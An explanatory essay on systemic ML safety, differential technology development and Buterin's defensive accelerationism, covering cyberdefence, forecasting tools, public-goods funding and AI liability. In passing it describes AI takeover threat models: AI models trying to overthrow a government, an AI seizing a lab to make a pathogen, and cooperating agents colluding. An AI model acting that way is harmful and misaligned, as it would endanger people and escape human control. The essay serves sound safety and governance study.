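# From Systemic Safety Research to Defensive Accelerationism and AI-Enabled Societal Defence

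## Systemic safety research in 2021: what it proposed

Systemic safety research uses machine learning (ML) to reduce hazards in the setting where AI systems operate, rather than hazards inside the models. ML software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that people write out. A researcher in systemic safety might build a program that detects intruders on a hospital's network, or one that helps a foreign minister judge how likely a border dispute is to become a war. Neither program improves the behaviour of any AI model, but the idea is that AI models will do less harm in a world with fewer network intrusions and fewer panicked decisions.

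Related programmes share much of this idea. Differential technology development aims to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power. Some people build AI tools to help the public reason and deliberate, while others plan for advanced AI to defend society against threats that AI creates.

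*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) sorts the safety problems of machine learning into four areas, the fourth of which is systemic safety. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper, written for other ML researchers, lists problems, gives reasons to work on them and suggests projects, but reports no experiments.

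### The four areas

Robustness research tries to build models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events. Monitoring research looks for malicious use and unexpected model behaviour, and checks how far people can trust a model's predictions. Alignment research tries to build models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to write down. Systemic safety research uses ML against broader risks to how people handle ML systems, such as cyberattacks.

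A self-driving car shows the difference. It needs robustness to handle a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down, and monitoring so that the person in the driver's seat knows when to take over. Alignment concerns the goals the car is built to pursue. Even if all three were in good order, the car could still kill someone if an attacker broke into the ordinary software around the driving model and took control of the car.

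Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point with the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering. The areas of research are like slices of cheese in a row. Each slice has holes, because every kind of protection fails somewhere, and a hazard does damage only when it gets through all of them. Even if researchers give a model good objectives, a freak event may still lead it to pursue the wrong goal, an attacker may compromise the software it runs on, and people still have to watch for abilities that emerge without warning. They therefore conclude that safety needs work on all four problems.

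They call the picture highly simplified, and one simplification matters for systemic safety. Slices protect best when their holes fall in different places, but some of these holes line up. A neural network that detects intruders is itself an ML model, and the authors warn in their pages on robustness that such a detector fails once adversaries learn to deceive it. They add that defences of ML models were struggling to keep up with attacks. A defender who relies on ML therefore inherits its weaknesses, and progress in the fourth area depends partly on progress in the first.

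### Why the setting matters

The central claim is that ML systems are more likely to fail or be misdirected when the context they operate in is insecure or turbulent.

ML systems work alongside traditional software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that software may gain control of an autonomous system without touching the model. Attackers could also steal models, so any that are private or unsuitable for wide circulation have to run on computers that outsiders cannot get into.

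Turbulence does harm through the people and institutions that steer ML systems. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a reliable system does not provide safety if the institution steering it makes bad decisions. They cite the Cold War, when nuclear weapons were a dependable technology but misunderstanding and political tension still brought the world close to catastrophe several times. They add that the most important decisions tend to be made in crises and that, as governments continue to turn ML into weapons, future crises may be as risky as those of the Cold War.

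The example shows that a technology can work as designed and still be extremely dangerous. It doesn't show how much of the danger from AI comes from the setting and how much from the models, and the paper estimates neither. The paper also gives a practical reason to start early in all four areas. Researchers built the Internet as an academic tool with little thought for security, and decades of patches have not fully secured it.

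### Cyberdefence, and what counts as defensive

Hacking took specialised skill in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that someone could fine-tune a strong model for hacking, meaning train it further on that task, and so enable far more people to mount attacks. The attacks might also become faster, stealthier and more likely to succeed. Since security works largely by making attacks difficult, having many different attacks that required almost no effort would undermine it.

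In that case, the offence-defence balance would shift, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to prevent or withstand the attack. A bicycle lock that takes twenty noisy minutes to cut on a busy street, rather than ten seconds, shifts the balance from the thief to the owner. The paper pointed to a bad precedent in ML itself, where attackers of models had a large advantage over defenders. It called the severity of the cyber risk speculative. It also noted that models were quickly learning to write code, while very little research applied deep learning (ML that uses large neural networks) to security.

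Most of the cybersecurity projects that "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposes are detectors. ML could spot intruders on a network, or impersonators. It could recognise a malicious program even when its writer has disguised the code. It could also learn how a piece of software normally behaves and raise an alarm when the software sends out data that it should not. Another proposed use is predicting the next phase of an attack. The paper suggests judging such a system by how early its warnings come, what share of them are right, what share of attacks it catches, and how well it explains itself. The paper also proposes using ML to find vulnerabilities, the flaws in code that let attackers in, and predicts that later systems will patch them too.

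Hendrycks and colleagues advised researchers to concentrate on techniques that are "clearly defensive". They were responding to the problem of dual use, where a capability serves both attackers and defenders. Lock picks, for example, allow a locksmith to help a tenant who has lost the key, but they also allow a burglar to break in. Security professionals have long benefited from dual use. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, then fix the weaknesses the testers find. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that offence and defence might mirror each other less in future, in which case research on attack would no longer help defenders as reliably.

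Where does the line run? Hendrycks co-wrote a later post, part of a sequence on what its authors called Pragmatic AI Safety, which gives an example of each side: detectors count as clearly defensive and automated penetration testers do not. That rule is hard to apply to one of the 2021 paper's own suggestions. A program that finds flaws in code is useful to whoever runs it. It protects people if the software's owner sees the results first and a patch follows, and neither condition is a property of the program. (The repair half of the proposal is on firmer ground, though a published patch can also show an attacker where the hole was.)

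The post also sets out objections, which its authors do not necessarily share. One is that funders would have to discourage work on stronger attack capabilities very firmly, or the whole area could do more harm than good. A more fundamental objection is that securing particular ML models against theft may be worthwhile, but better security in general does nothing about the largest risks from AI. On that view, there is little reason to protect the wider setting, at least for the sake of AI safety, and it would be better to guard the laboratories.

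### Forecasts and advice for people in charge

The other half of the agenda is for political leaders and for command and control centres, the headquarters that direct military operations. Hendrycks and colleagues call this approach speculative. It consists of forecasting and advice.

Forecasters, as "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the term, assign probabilities to events over the next few months or years in areas such as geopolitics, epidemics and industry. They are scored on how often they are right and on calibration, which means that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. To forecast well, they must combine information from many unstructured sources and revise their estimates as news comes in. The paper suggested that ML systems might process more information than people can, work faster, stay nonpartisan and consider more perspectives. It proposed testing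 them on history by giving a model only the data from before a pivotal event and comparing its forecast with what happened. Whether machines could forecast well was an open question in 2021, and later experiments bear on it.

The advisory systems would help people notice risks that nobody has raised, whereas forecasting refines estimates of risks already identified. Such a system would suggest questions to ask and bring up similar past cases, along with base rates (how often such events happen in general). Eventually it might identify the people a decision affects, propose options and point out trade-offs. Both tools are meant to reduce rash decisions and accidental escalation, and neither is proposed as a replacement for human decision-makers.

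The paper cautions that people may rely too much on a forecasting tool and that the tool may encourage them to take risks. It supports the first caution with James Hedlund's work on risk compensation, the tendency of people who feel protected to behave less carefully, as when a driver with better brakes follows the next car more closely. The caution concerns accurate tools, so better forecasts do not remove it. If anything, a general who has seen the system be right forty times will question it less the next time. The paper asks for careful presentation of the data but proposes no other remedy.

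Hendrycks and his co-author later listed a stronger version of the same worry, from Nassim Taleb's book *Antifragile*, that relying on forecasts leaves people more exposed to rare extreme events and gives them a false sense of security. A benchmark to test this would have to span decades of historical data to include enough such events to measure anything, yet these are the events for which leaders would most want the forecasting tool.

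The third caution in the 2021 paper applies to all of systemic safety. The authors concede that techno-solutionism, the belief that technical fixes will solve social problems, has limitations, and they say that policy and governance work will be integral to using ML safely. They leave that work aside because they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers. This is a fair division of labour for a research agenda, but it leaves out the hardest step, which is getting a ministry to adopt a forecasting system and use it sensibly.

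Much of the later work in this area is about societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms, in this case those connected with AI. A town shows resilience to storms when it trims the trees near its power lines, runs the hospital on a generator during a blackout, repairs the lines within a day and buries them the following year. The detectors, patches and forecasts proposed in 2021 mostly help to prevent a shock or see it coming, and the paper proposes no project for recovering from one. Hendrycks and colleagues also have a different purpose from the later work. They mention attacks on power grids as a threat to international security, but their main reason for securing the setting in which ML systems operate is to keep those systems from failing or falling into the wrong hands.

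### From "External" to "Systemic", and a third topic

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called its fourth area "External Safety" when it was released in September 2021. The name changed to "Systemic Safety" during revisions that ended in June 2022. One copy of the paper uses the new name in the abstract and overview table but keeps "External Safety" as the section heading. Another copy uses the new name throughout and replaces "external context" with "larger context". The projects and arguments are the same under either name. Hendrycks (2023) kept "Systemic Safety" in a summary with the same title as the paper.

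The 2021 paper called its two topics examples, and mentioned that systemic safety might one day also include tools for auditing the ML industry and the use of ML to help people cooperate. The second suggestion later became a topic of its own. ML Safety, the website of a research community concerned with risks from advanced AI, lists cooperative AI under systemic safety, alongside improved epistemics (how people form beliefs and judge evidence) and improved cyberdefence. Cooperative AI research aims to make failures of cooperation, among AI systems and between them and humans, rarer and less severe.

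In their post, Hendrycks and his co-author argue for all three topics directly from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They explain that much of the 2021 paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of this risk. They argue that alignment matters very little if somebody can hack the aligned system, that cyberattacks could push great powers towards war and worse weapons, and that better judgement might keep a leader from a catastrophic mistake in a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. They rated each topic with one to three dots, shown here as numbers.

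| Topic | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Improved epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The dots are the judgements of people who wanted to recruit researchers and who give no method for assigning them. Their reasons are more useful than the scores. Cyberdefence scores high on tractability because it applies existing ML and may need no new fundamental research. It loses a point on importance because reckless actors might build a powerful system themselves even if they cannot steal one. Epistemics is included tentatively, because better forecasting may turn out to require simply a more capable model. The research would then speed up the AI progress it was meant to make safer, and the post would discourage it.

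The post gives cooperative AI the top mark for importance because a group of cooperating systems might rein in a single power-seeking system. The topic fits the definition of systemic safety less well than the other two, since much of the work would go into the dispositions of the AI agents, such as a readiness to help strangers. The main objection is that agents that are good at cooperating may also be good at colluding. The post proposes choosing dispositions that help with cooperation but not collusion. Helping strangers fits because it benefits a large and open group, while collusion needs a closed group and usually secrecy.

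## Differential technology development: the argument about order of arrival

While the 2021 agenda was mostly about which protections to build, differential technology development is about when they need to arrive. It covers engineered viruses and microscopic machines as well as AI. If a dangerous technology arrives before the defence against it, society faces a risk that it would have avoided if the defence had come first. So people who cannot stop a technology should still try to influence whether its countermeasures arrive before it does.

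The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He began by arguing that somebody will probably develop any feasible technology that promises large profits, even if it is banned, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but not for destructive microscopic robots that copy themselves, because a single breach could wipe out humanity.

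But Bostrom thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, which would build machines to atomic precision, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless it comes from a country "we identify as responsible" and adds to that country's lead over potential enemies. This exception depends heavily on who judges which countries are responsible.

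*Differential Technology Development*, a later book chapter by Anders Sandberg, reviews how well past bans on technology have worked. Canada prohibited margarine for decades, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but code crossed borders too easily. States have mostly kept to a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. He found no completely effective ban, but even an imperfect one can delay a technology by years, which is all the argument about order of arrival requires.

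Bostrom saw the principle as a reason to hurry the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argued in 2002 that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other risks, for instance by shortening the time between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he discussed the preferred order of arrival and expected superintelligence to nearly eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts.

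*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the same principle to argue for delay. It separates state risk, which builds up while the world remains vulnerable, from step risk, which comes from a single transition. If AI carries the largest step risk, another year of delay might lower total risk even if nobody can delay the other dangerous technologies. Delay is worthwhile if safety researchers use the extra year to make the arrival of superintelligence safer, but if the dangers are much the same whenever it arrives, waiting only prolongs exposure to other risks.

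The philosopher Toby Ord put more weight on acceleration in *The Precipice* (2020). He accepted that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, and suggested speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom's 2019 formulation, quoted in the introductory post *Differential technological development*, still called for both slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes Buterin's adaptation as putting more emphasis on speeding up defence than on slowing offence.

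### Three kinds of protective technology

Sandberg also worked on *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), a fuller academic statement of the strategy addressed to governments, philanthropists and companies. Sandbrink and colleagues observed that efforts at responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. But one technology can also reduce the harm from another without changing it, as solar panels do with coal. They advised funders and regulators to look for such cases across all the technologies under development, and then to adjust the timing of their development.

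They sort the risk-reducing technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. The examples here come from Sandberg's chapter.

A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. For example, from the 1960s, coded locks called permissive action links reduced the risk that somebody would misuse a nuclear warhead.

A defensive technology reduces a risk without modifying its source. Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags, which fit slightly awkwardly because they are parts of the car. A universal vaccine, effective against a whole class of viruses, would fit better, and so would most of the network intrusion detectors in the 2021 agenda.

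A substitute technology provides a similar benefit with less risk, as when manufacturers replace ozone-depleting chemicals with safer ones. A user who switches to a substitute no longer needs the dangerous technology, which is an advantage the other two kinds lack.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A dangerous technology arrives in year 5, and protection against it arrives in year 8. In between, the chance of catastrophe is 2% a year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all three years is 0.98³, or about 94.1%, so the total risk is about 5.9%.

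| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Protection two years earlier | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Both two years later | Year 7 | Year 10 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Protection two years earlier, danger one year earlier | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 | 4.0% |

Only the gap matters here. Delaying both technologies equally leaves the gap at three years and changes nothing. In the last row, the push to develop protection also helps whoever is building the dangerous technology, which removes about half the benefit. If the push brought that technology forward by more than two years, it would do net harm.

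The most important assumption is that the protection works completely and everybody adopts it at once. Suppose instead that it removes only half of the yearly risk, so that 1% a year remains. Over the first twenty years, the total risk is then 16.6% with the original dates and 14.9% with protection two years earlier, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points instead of 3.9. Slow adoption also prolongs the unprotected period after the invention exists. Sandberg notes that the US military resented permissive action links and lagged for years in fitting them, and that it may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

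The example also holds the yearly risk constant, although that risk would probably rise as more people got hold of the technology. It ignores how attackers respond to a defence, which attacker-defender models try to capture. It also leaves out the downsides of an equal delay, which postpones whatever good the technologies would do and leaves people exposed to other risks in the meantime.

Slowing down after the danger has arrived is different from postponing its arrival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI development, including a ceiling on risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's fitted estimate, the ceiling raises the risk of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. This is because development has to slow so much that the monthly risk, though lower, can add up to a larger total over the many extra months. The figure depends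 on the model's definition of the hazard and is not a forecast, but it is a good reason to ask what people will get done during a slowdown before recommending one.

### When the strategy can work

Sandbrink and colleagues set two conditions. Someone must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and someone must be able to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They concluded that both conditions can sometimes be met.

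The claims made for differential technology development became more modest as the paper was revised. In 2022, the subtitle of *Differential technology development* called the idea a "principle". By December 2023, the subtitle called it a "consideration", and the abstract cautioned that it does not replace broader governance of innovation. The peer-reviewed version dropped the old name from its title and became *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024).

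Reasonable evidence suggests that people can speed up a technology. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each probably brought their technology forward by a decade or more, but he considers them bad precedents because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power is a better precedent. Persistent investment paid off even though the technology was uncompetitive at first. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so five doublings cut it to about a third.

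Solar also had a core technology that engineers could keep improving, which is one of Sandberg's conditions. A protection that needs entirely new tools may come too late or never. He also wants the protection to act directly on the problem, spread easily and respond to research funding, and it should be possible to make the protection itself safe.

Encryption that can withstand quantum computers meets these conditions unusually well. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption. Cryptographers know roughly what the attack will be, and the National Security Agency, Google and others are working on replacements before such machines exist. General-purpose technologies are much harder to classify because their effects are indirect and mixed, which seriously limits how well the argument applies to AI.

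The conditions don't specify who pays. Michael Nielsen (2024) sees the larger problem as aligning the institutions of a liberal society, especially the market, with differential technology development. A company can sell a more capable product, but it has trouble charging the rest of the world for the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

### Judging a technology early enough

Putting technologies in a better order requires knowing which ones are dangerous. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a dilemma that the historian of science David Collingridge identified. Early in a technology's development, when control would be easiest, people know too little about its harms to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, control is harder.

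Even specialists with strong reasons to foresee how research will be used can misjudge it. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no significant value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that prediction often fails, but not always. It is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, as cars did, so that people can observe the harm and respond.

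Sandbrink and colleagues added in 2022 that the strategy may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is true of cars and coal, but it is much less reassuring for the self-replicating machines that led Bostrom to the argument, because the first accident may leave nobody able to learn from it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is to scale a technology up slowly and learn about it while it is small. Its model can include a rate at which mitigation makes a harmful technology safe, and that rate falls or stays level as the technology grows. Slow growth then gives people time both to learn about the technology and to repair it. This approach still requires that the technology do limited damage at small scale.

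### Protective research that speeds up the danger

The last row of the worked example is a realistic possibility. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the parts of technology are so intertwined that only an end to all technological progress would hold back the harmful ones. He added that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps five years. This is a strong argument against trying to prevent harmful technologies permanently, but it is a weaker argument than it looks against changing the order in which technologies arrive, since five years is longer than the whole gap in the example.

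Vaccines, which Bostrom listed among the protective technologies, are a harder case for him. In Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, Sandbrink explained that developers of vaccines and gene therapies now engineer viruses to deliver treatments, and that some of their methods could also be used on viruses that can cause a pandemic. Most of these researchers have never had to think about misuse.

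Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, used rough numbers to show how research meant to prevent pandemics can cause more than it prevents. In his example, scientists find a dangerous virus in nature, and their discovery allows the world to prevent it from ever spreading to humans. He puts the chance that this virus would otherwise have caused a pandemic this century at 1 in 100. But the scientists have to publish its genome to persuade anybody to act, and he supposes a 1% chance each year that somebody uses it to start a pandemic. Over a century, that comes to about one expected pandemic caused, against 0.01 prevented. Both inputs are guesses, but the misuse estimate would have to be about a hundred times too high for the two to be equal.

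The reply is to choose more carefully among the technologies within a field. Sandberg, for example, suggests vaccines delivered without a viral carrier as a safer alternative. This works where such an alternative exists and performs about as well. It also means that "vaccines" is too broad a category to classify as either risk-reducing or risk-increasing, and the same is probably true of "cybersecurity".

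### When only one actor holds back

Bostrom himself raised the last objection, that outlawing a destructive technology in most countries may not make anyone much safer if a less scrupulous country develops it anyway. He wanted an international framework, but he doubted that every country would join. He argued that if inaction would very probably lead to existential catastrophe, a coalition should be ready to use force against a country that refused regulation.

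Sandberg uses the unilateralist's curse to explain the difficulty. The curse arises when any one of many actors can do something that affects everyone. Suppose ten laboratories independently assess a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. If one does, the restraint of the other nine does not stop the project, though it may delay it if those nine would have been faster.

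His answer is to put more effort into acceleration, where the same arithmetic helps. If ten funders each have only a 10% chance of recognising a good protective project, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of them pays for it. Funders also don't need a treaty to support protective work such as better air filters. But this reasoning assumes the project is protective. If one funder mistakes a dangerous project for a protective one and funds it, the other nine cannot stop it by declining to pay.

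## Defensive accelerationism: what Buterin proposed and how he revised it

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) adds to differential technology development the political condition that protection should not concentrate power. Buterin (2023) proposed it in *My techno-optimism* as an answer to people who wanted to speed up all technology. One was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto a month earlier had praised technology and the markets that build it. Others belonged to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants the benefits of technical progress as soon as possible.

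Buterin agreed with much of this. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars look like brief dips in the chart, and he thought delaying technology by a decade would be extremely harmful. He disagreed about how technology should be directed. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because people who worried about climate change paid for the research. Profit-seeking alone would not have produced either result. He was also uneasy about e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons, which seemed to him to require believing that the strongest military power will reliably be on the right side.

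He made an exception for AI, which he considered a new kind of mind that could overtake people. A superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors. But he distrusted plans to prevent this by giving a small group extreme and secretive power.

The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. To connect them, Buterin starts with the example of Switzerland, which leaves a great deal of power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He thinks Switzerland has survived partly because its mountainous terrain is hard to invade. Where defence is hard, he expects a period of war followed by rule by the strongest. Defensive technology can have some of the same effects as mountainous terrain. If computers are hard to break into, for example, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers.

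The link between defence and democracy is plausible but loose. A valley that is hard to invade can protect a local tyrant as well as a democratic canton, and Buterin notes that when central power is distant, local powers have room to steal and oppress.

### Four fields of defence

Two of Buterin's four fields cover the physical world, one at the scale of buildings and supply lines and the other at the scale of biology. The other two are cyber defence and information defence, which he separates by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Protecting a digital wallet is cyber defence because nearly everyone agrees that somebody who breaks into one is a thief, while countering misleading posts is information defence because people often disagree about whether a popular post is misleading.

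**Physical defence.** Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile defence. Most deaths from a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so communities that can manage without long supply lines would lose fewer people. His example of resilient communications is Starlink, which kept Ukraine connected during the war. Its terminals connect to satellites, so they still work when local cables are cut. Starlink is an odd example for d/acc, though, because one company controls the satellites.

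**Biological defence.** Buterin wants several partial protections against disease at once, because together they can shrink an outbreak that would grow with only one. Air filters trap many of the particles that infected people breathe out, so others inhale fewer, and nobody has to identify the virus first. As an invented example, suppose each case of a disease would normally lead to three more. If filtering halves that number, each case leads to 1.5 more, and an outbreak of 100 cases grows to almost 5,800 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If masks and staying home cut the number by a further 40%, each case leads to 0.9 more, and the tenth round has about 35. Buterin also wants people to have vaccines that they can make locally within a month of a pandemic starting. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall, supports such work on condition that it is open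 source, meaning that anyone may inspect and reuse it.

On cyber defence, the 2023 essay concentrates on blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, a passport holder could prove she is a unique citizen of her country without revealing which citizen she is. A website could then keep out fake accounts without collecting names.

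Buterin later gave more attention to formal verification, in which engineers write down precisely what a program must and must not do, then use a computer to check a mathematical proof that it always complies. Such a proof covers every input, whereas testing tries only some. In September 2026 he argued that an AI able to prove very hard theorems could also prove complicated programs secure, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. The difficult part is defining "secure", and he said a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something. For example, a proof that a banking app never overdraws an account doesn't protect a customer whose password has leaked.

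**Information defence.** Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve of. A note with 60 supporters on each side can therefore beat one with 900 supporters all on one side, so neither side gains much by sending a crowd to vote. No official has to decide what is true. But an accurate note on a divisive subject may never win approval from both sides.

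Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, liked the essay but doubted that people could so easily classify technologies as offensive or defensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A group can also kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that does not make the vaccine an offensive technology. Buterin had already answered this objection by arguing that "freedom" is also ambiguous at the edges but is still a useful principle. His answer is adequate for air filters but less convincing for AI.

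Nielsen also questioned whether open source spreads power as widely as Buterin hoped. Anyone may modify an open-source browser, but only a tiny fraction of people know how, and fewer have the time. Everyone else uses what the toolmakers give them. He has the same reservation about differential technology development in general, which he describes as assuming that the cure for technology is more technology, because the people who build that technology gain influence over those who only use it.

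### What happens without each part

In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January, Buterin (2025) defended combining defence, decentralization and acceleration by considering what would happen without each one.

Without the emphasis on defence, people spread powerful technology widely and hope that nobody can dominate. But if attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. Spreading AI widely also does not stop humans as a whole from losing power to AIs.

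Without decentralization, the central authority that directs the defence may itself become the source of danger. Slowing down instead of accelerating gives up the benefits of growth and lets whoever cheats on the restrictions get ahead. Buterin allowed that slowing down can work for a while, citing nuclear non-proliferation, but he did not think it could work forever.

In the 2023 essay, Buterin admitted that he had forced some tools into the category of "defence". Pol.is, for instance, helps a divided group find statements that its factions agree on, and there may be no attacker. In the 2025 essay, he addressed this by adding an axis running from "survive" to "thrive". Community Notes is nearer "survive", since it has to work among hostile users, and pol.is is nearer "thrive".

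The same science often serves both ends of the new axis. Solar panels and batteries keep a building running when the grid fails and support clean economic growth. Cheap medical imaging could help treat disease and help build brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain directly to a machine. Those interfaces were part of Buterin's long-term answer to superintelligence, in which people would gradually merge with AI instead of competing with it. The new axis makes d/acc more attractive but less selective. Almost any useful technology helps people thrive, so the label gives less guidance on what to fund first.

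### Paying for defence

Nielsen's main economic objection was that Buterin had not explained how to make safety profitable. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. D/acc makes this problem harder because someone who publishes a vaccine recipe for any clinic to use gives up the usual way of charging for it.

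Buterin's answer is better funding for public goods, which benefit many people but are hard to sell to them. He had long supported quadratic funding, which adds matching money to small donations. In its standard form, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people giving $1 each produce a total of $10,000, while one person giving $100 produces $100, before the organisers scale the totals to fit their budget. This rewards broad support, but Buterin acknowledged that it can become a popularity contest. It also neglects background software that few donors have heard of. Another method uses a small panel of experts to pay projects after they succeed, but this can favour the experts' friends.

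His newest proposal in the essay, deep funding, tries to avoid both problems. It works in four steps:

1. The organisers draw a dependency graph, which is a map of which projects contributed to which others.
2. Jurors each receive a small random sample of comparisons. A juror might say whether project A or project B contributed more to outcome C, and by how much.
3. Anyone may submit an AI model that estimates all the contributions in the graph, including those that no juror has looked at.
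4. The organisers combine the models, choosing the weights that best fit the jurors' answers, and use the result to divide the money.

Suppose $100,000 goes to an open-source air tester. The graph assigns 40% of the credit for its success to the tester's own developers, 45% to a sensor library and 15% to a charting tool. A third of the sensor library's share goes to a mathematics package it depends on, so the library keeps $30,000 and the package receives $15,000, even though no donor voted for the package.

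Buterin asks jurors for comparisons because people are bad at judging total value. In one study, people said they would pay about $80 whether it saved 2,000 birds or 200,000. The sampling lets each juror spend a long time on a few questions, and the open competition limits the bias of any one model.

The models are still fitted to the jurors, so if most jurors share a prejudice, the best-fitting combination will reproduce it across the whole graph. Someone also has to decide how much an air tester should get compared with a vaccine. Deep funding divides money that somebody has already given, so it leaves most of Nielsen's question unanswered.

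### Too little time to build

Buterin found the criticism from people working on AI safety most compelling. They argued that society could build all of these defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but that AI might match humans generally in three years and reach superintelligence three years after that. Accelerating good technology would then not be enough. Governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology, with regulation strong enough to upset powerful people.

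The objection is strong because every field in d/acc involves slow work. People must install filters in schools and offices, replace old software and persuade others to use new tools. The environmental successes in the 2023 essay also took decades. One generation of technology caused a problem and the next fixed it, and people could observe the smog and the damaged ozone layer while they worked on the repair. If the first failure of superintelligent AI were fatal, people would have no chance to observe the problem and fix it.

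Buterin conceded that his first essay had no specific strategy for slowing anything down, beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. His partial reply was that AI also speeds up defensive work. It was already making software easier to write, and advances in biotechnology were making new treatments more accessible. But these advances speed up design much more than installation. Even if an AI designed a better air filter in an afternoon, people would still have to install it in a million classrooms.

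The objection has since become more pressing. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI automates AI research, and sees a risk that an out-of-control group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He thinks developers should probably slow down now. These are one expert's forecasts, but if he is right about the timing, most of Buterin's defences would arrive late.

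### Liability and a pause button

Buterin asked what regulation he would support if AI risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He wanted to avoid two weaknesses of existing proposals. First, some rules fit only current technology. SB-1047, a failed California bill, covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. Second, some proposals exempted the military, even though he thought armed forces were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

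Buterin's first choice was liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause. He preferred to hold users liable first because they decide what an AI does, and he expected this to favour tools that follow a person's intentions over systems that act independently. Since many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, he would also hold developers liable, along with the companies that offer AI as a service.

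He then suggested extending liability to the owners and operators of equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI broke into a badly protected laboratory and used its machines to make a pathogen, the laboratory would be liable too. This part of the proposal is closest to d/acc because it would give every hospital, factory and data centre a reason to improve its own security without an authority telling it how.

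Liability is a weaker deterrent when the potential harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Society would gain from spending up to $1 billion to remove that risk. But the company can lose only $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but not for human extinction, which would leave no one to claim damages. Buterin acknowledged a further limit, that liability does not reach militaries and other actors above the law.

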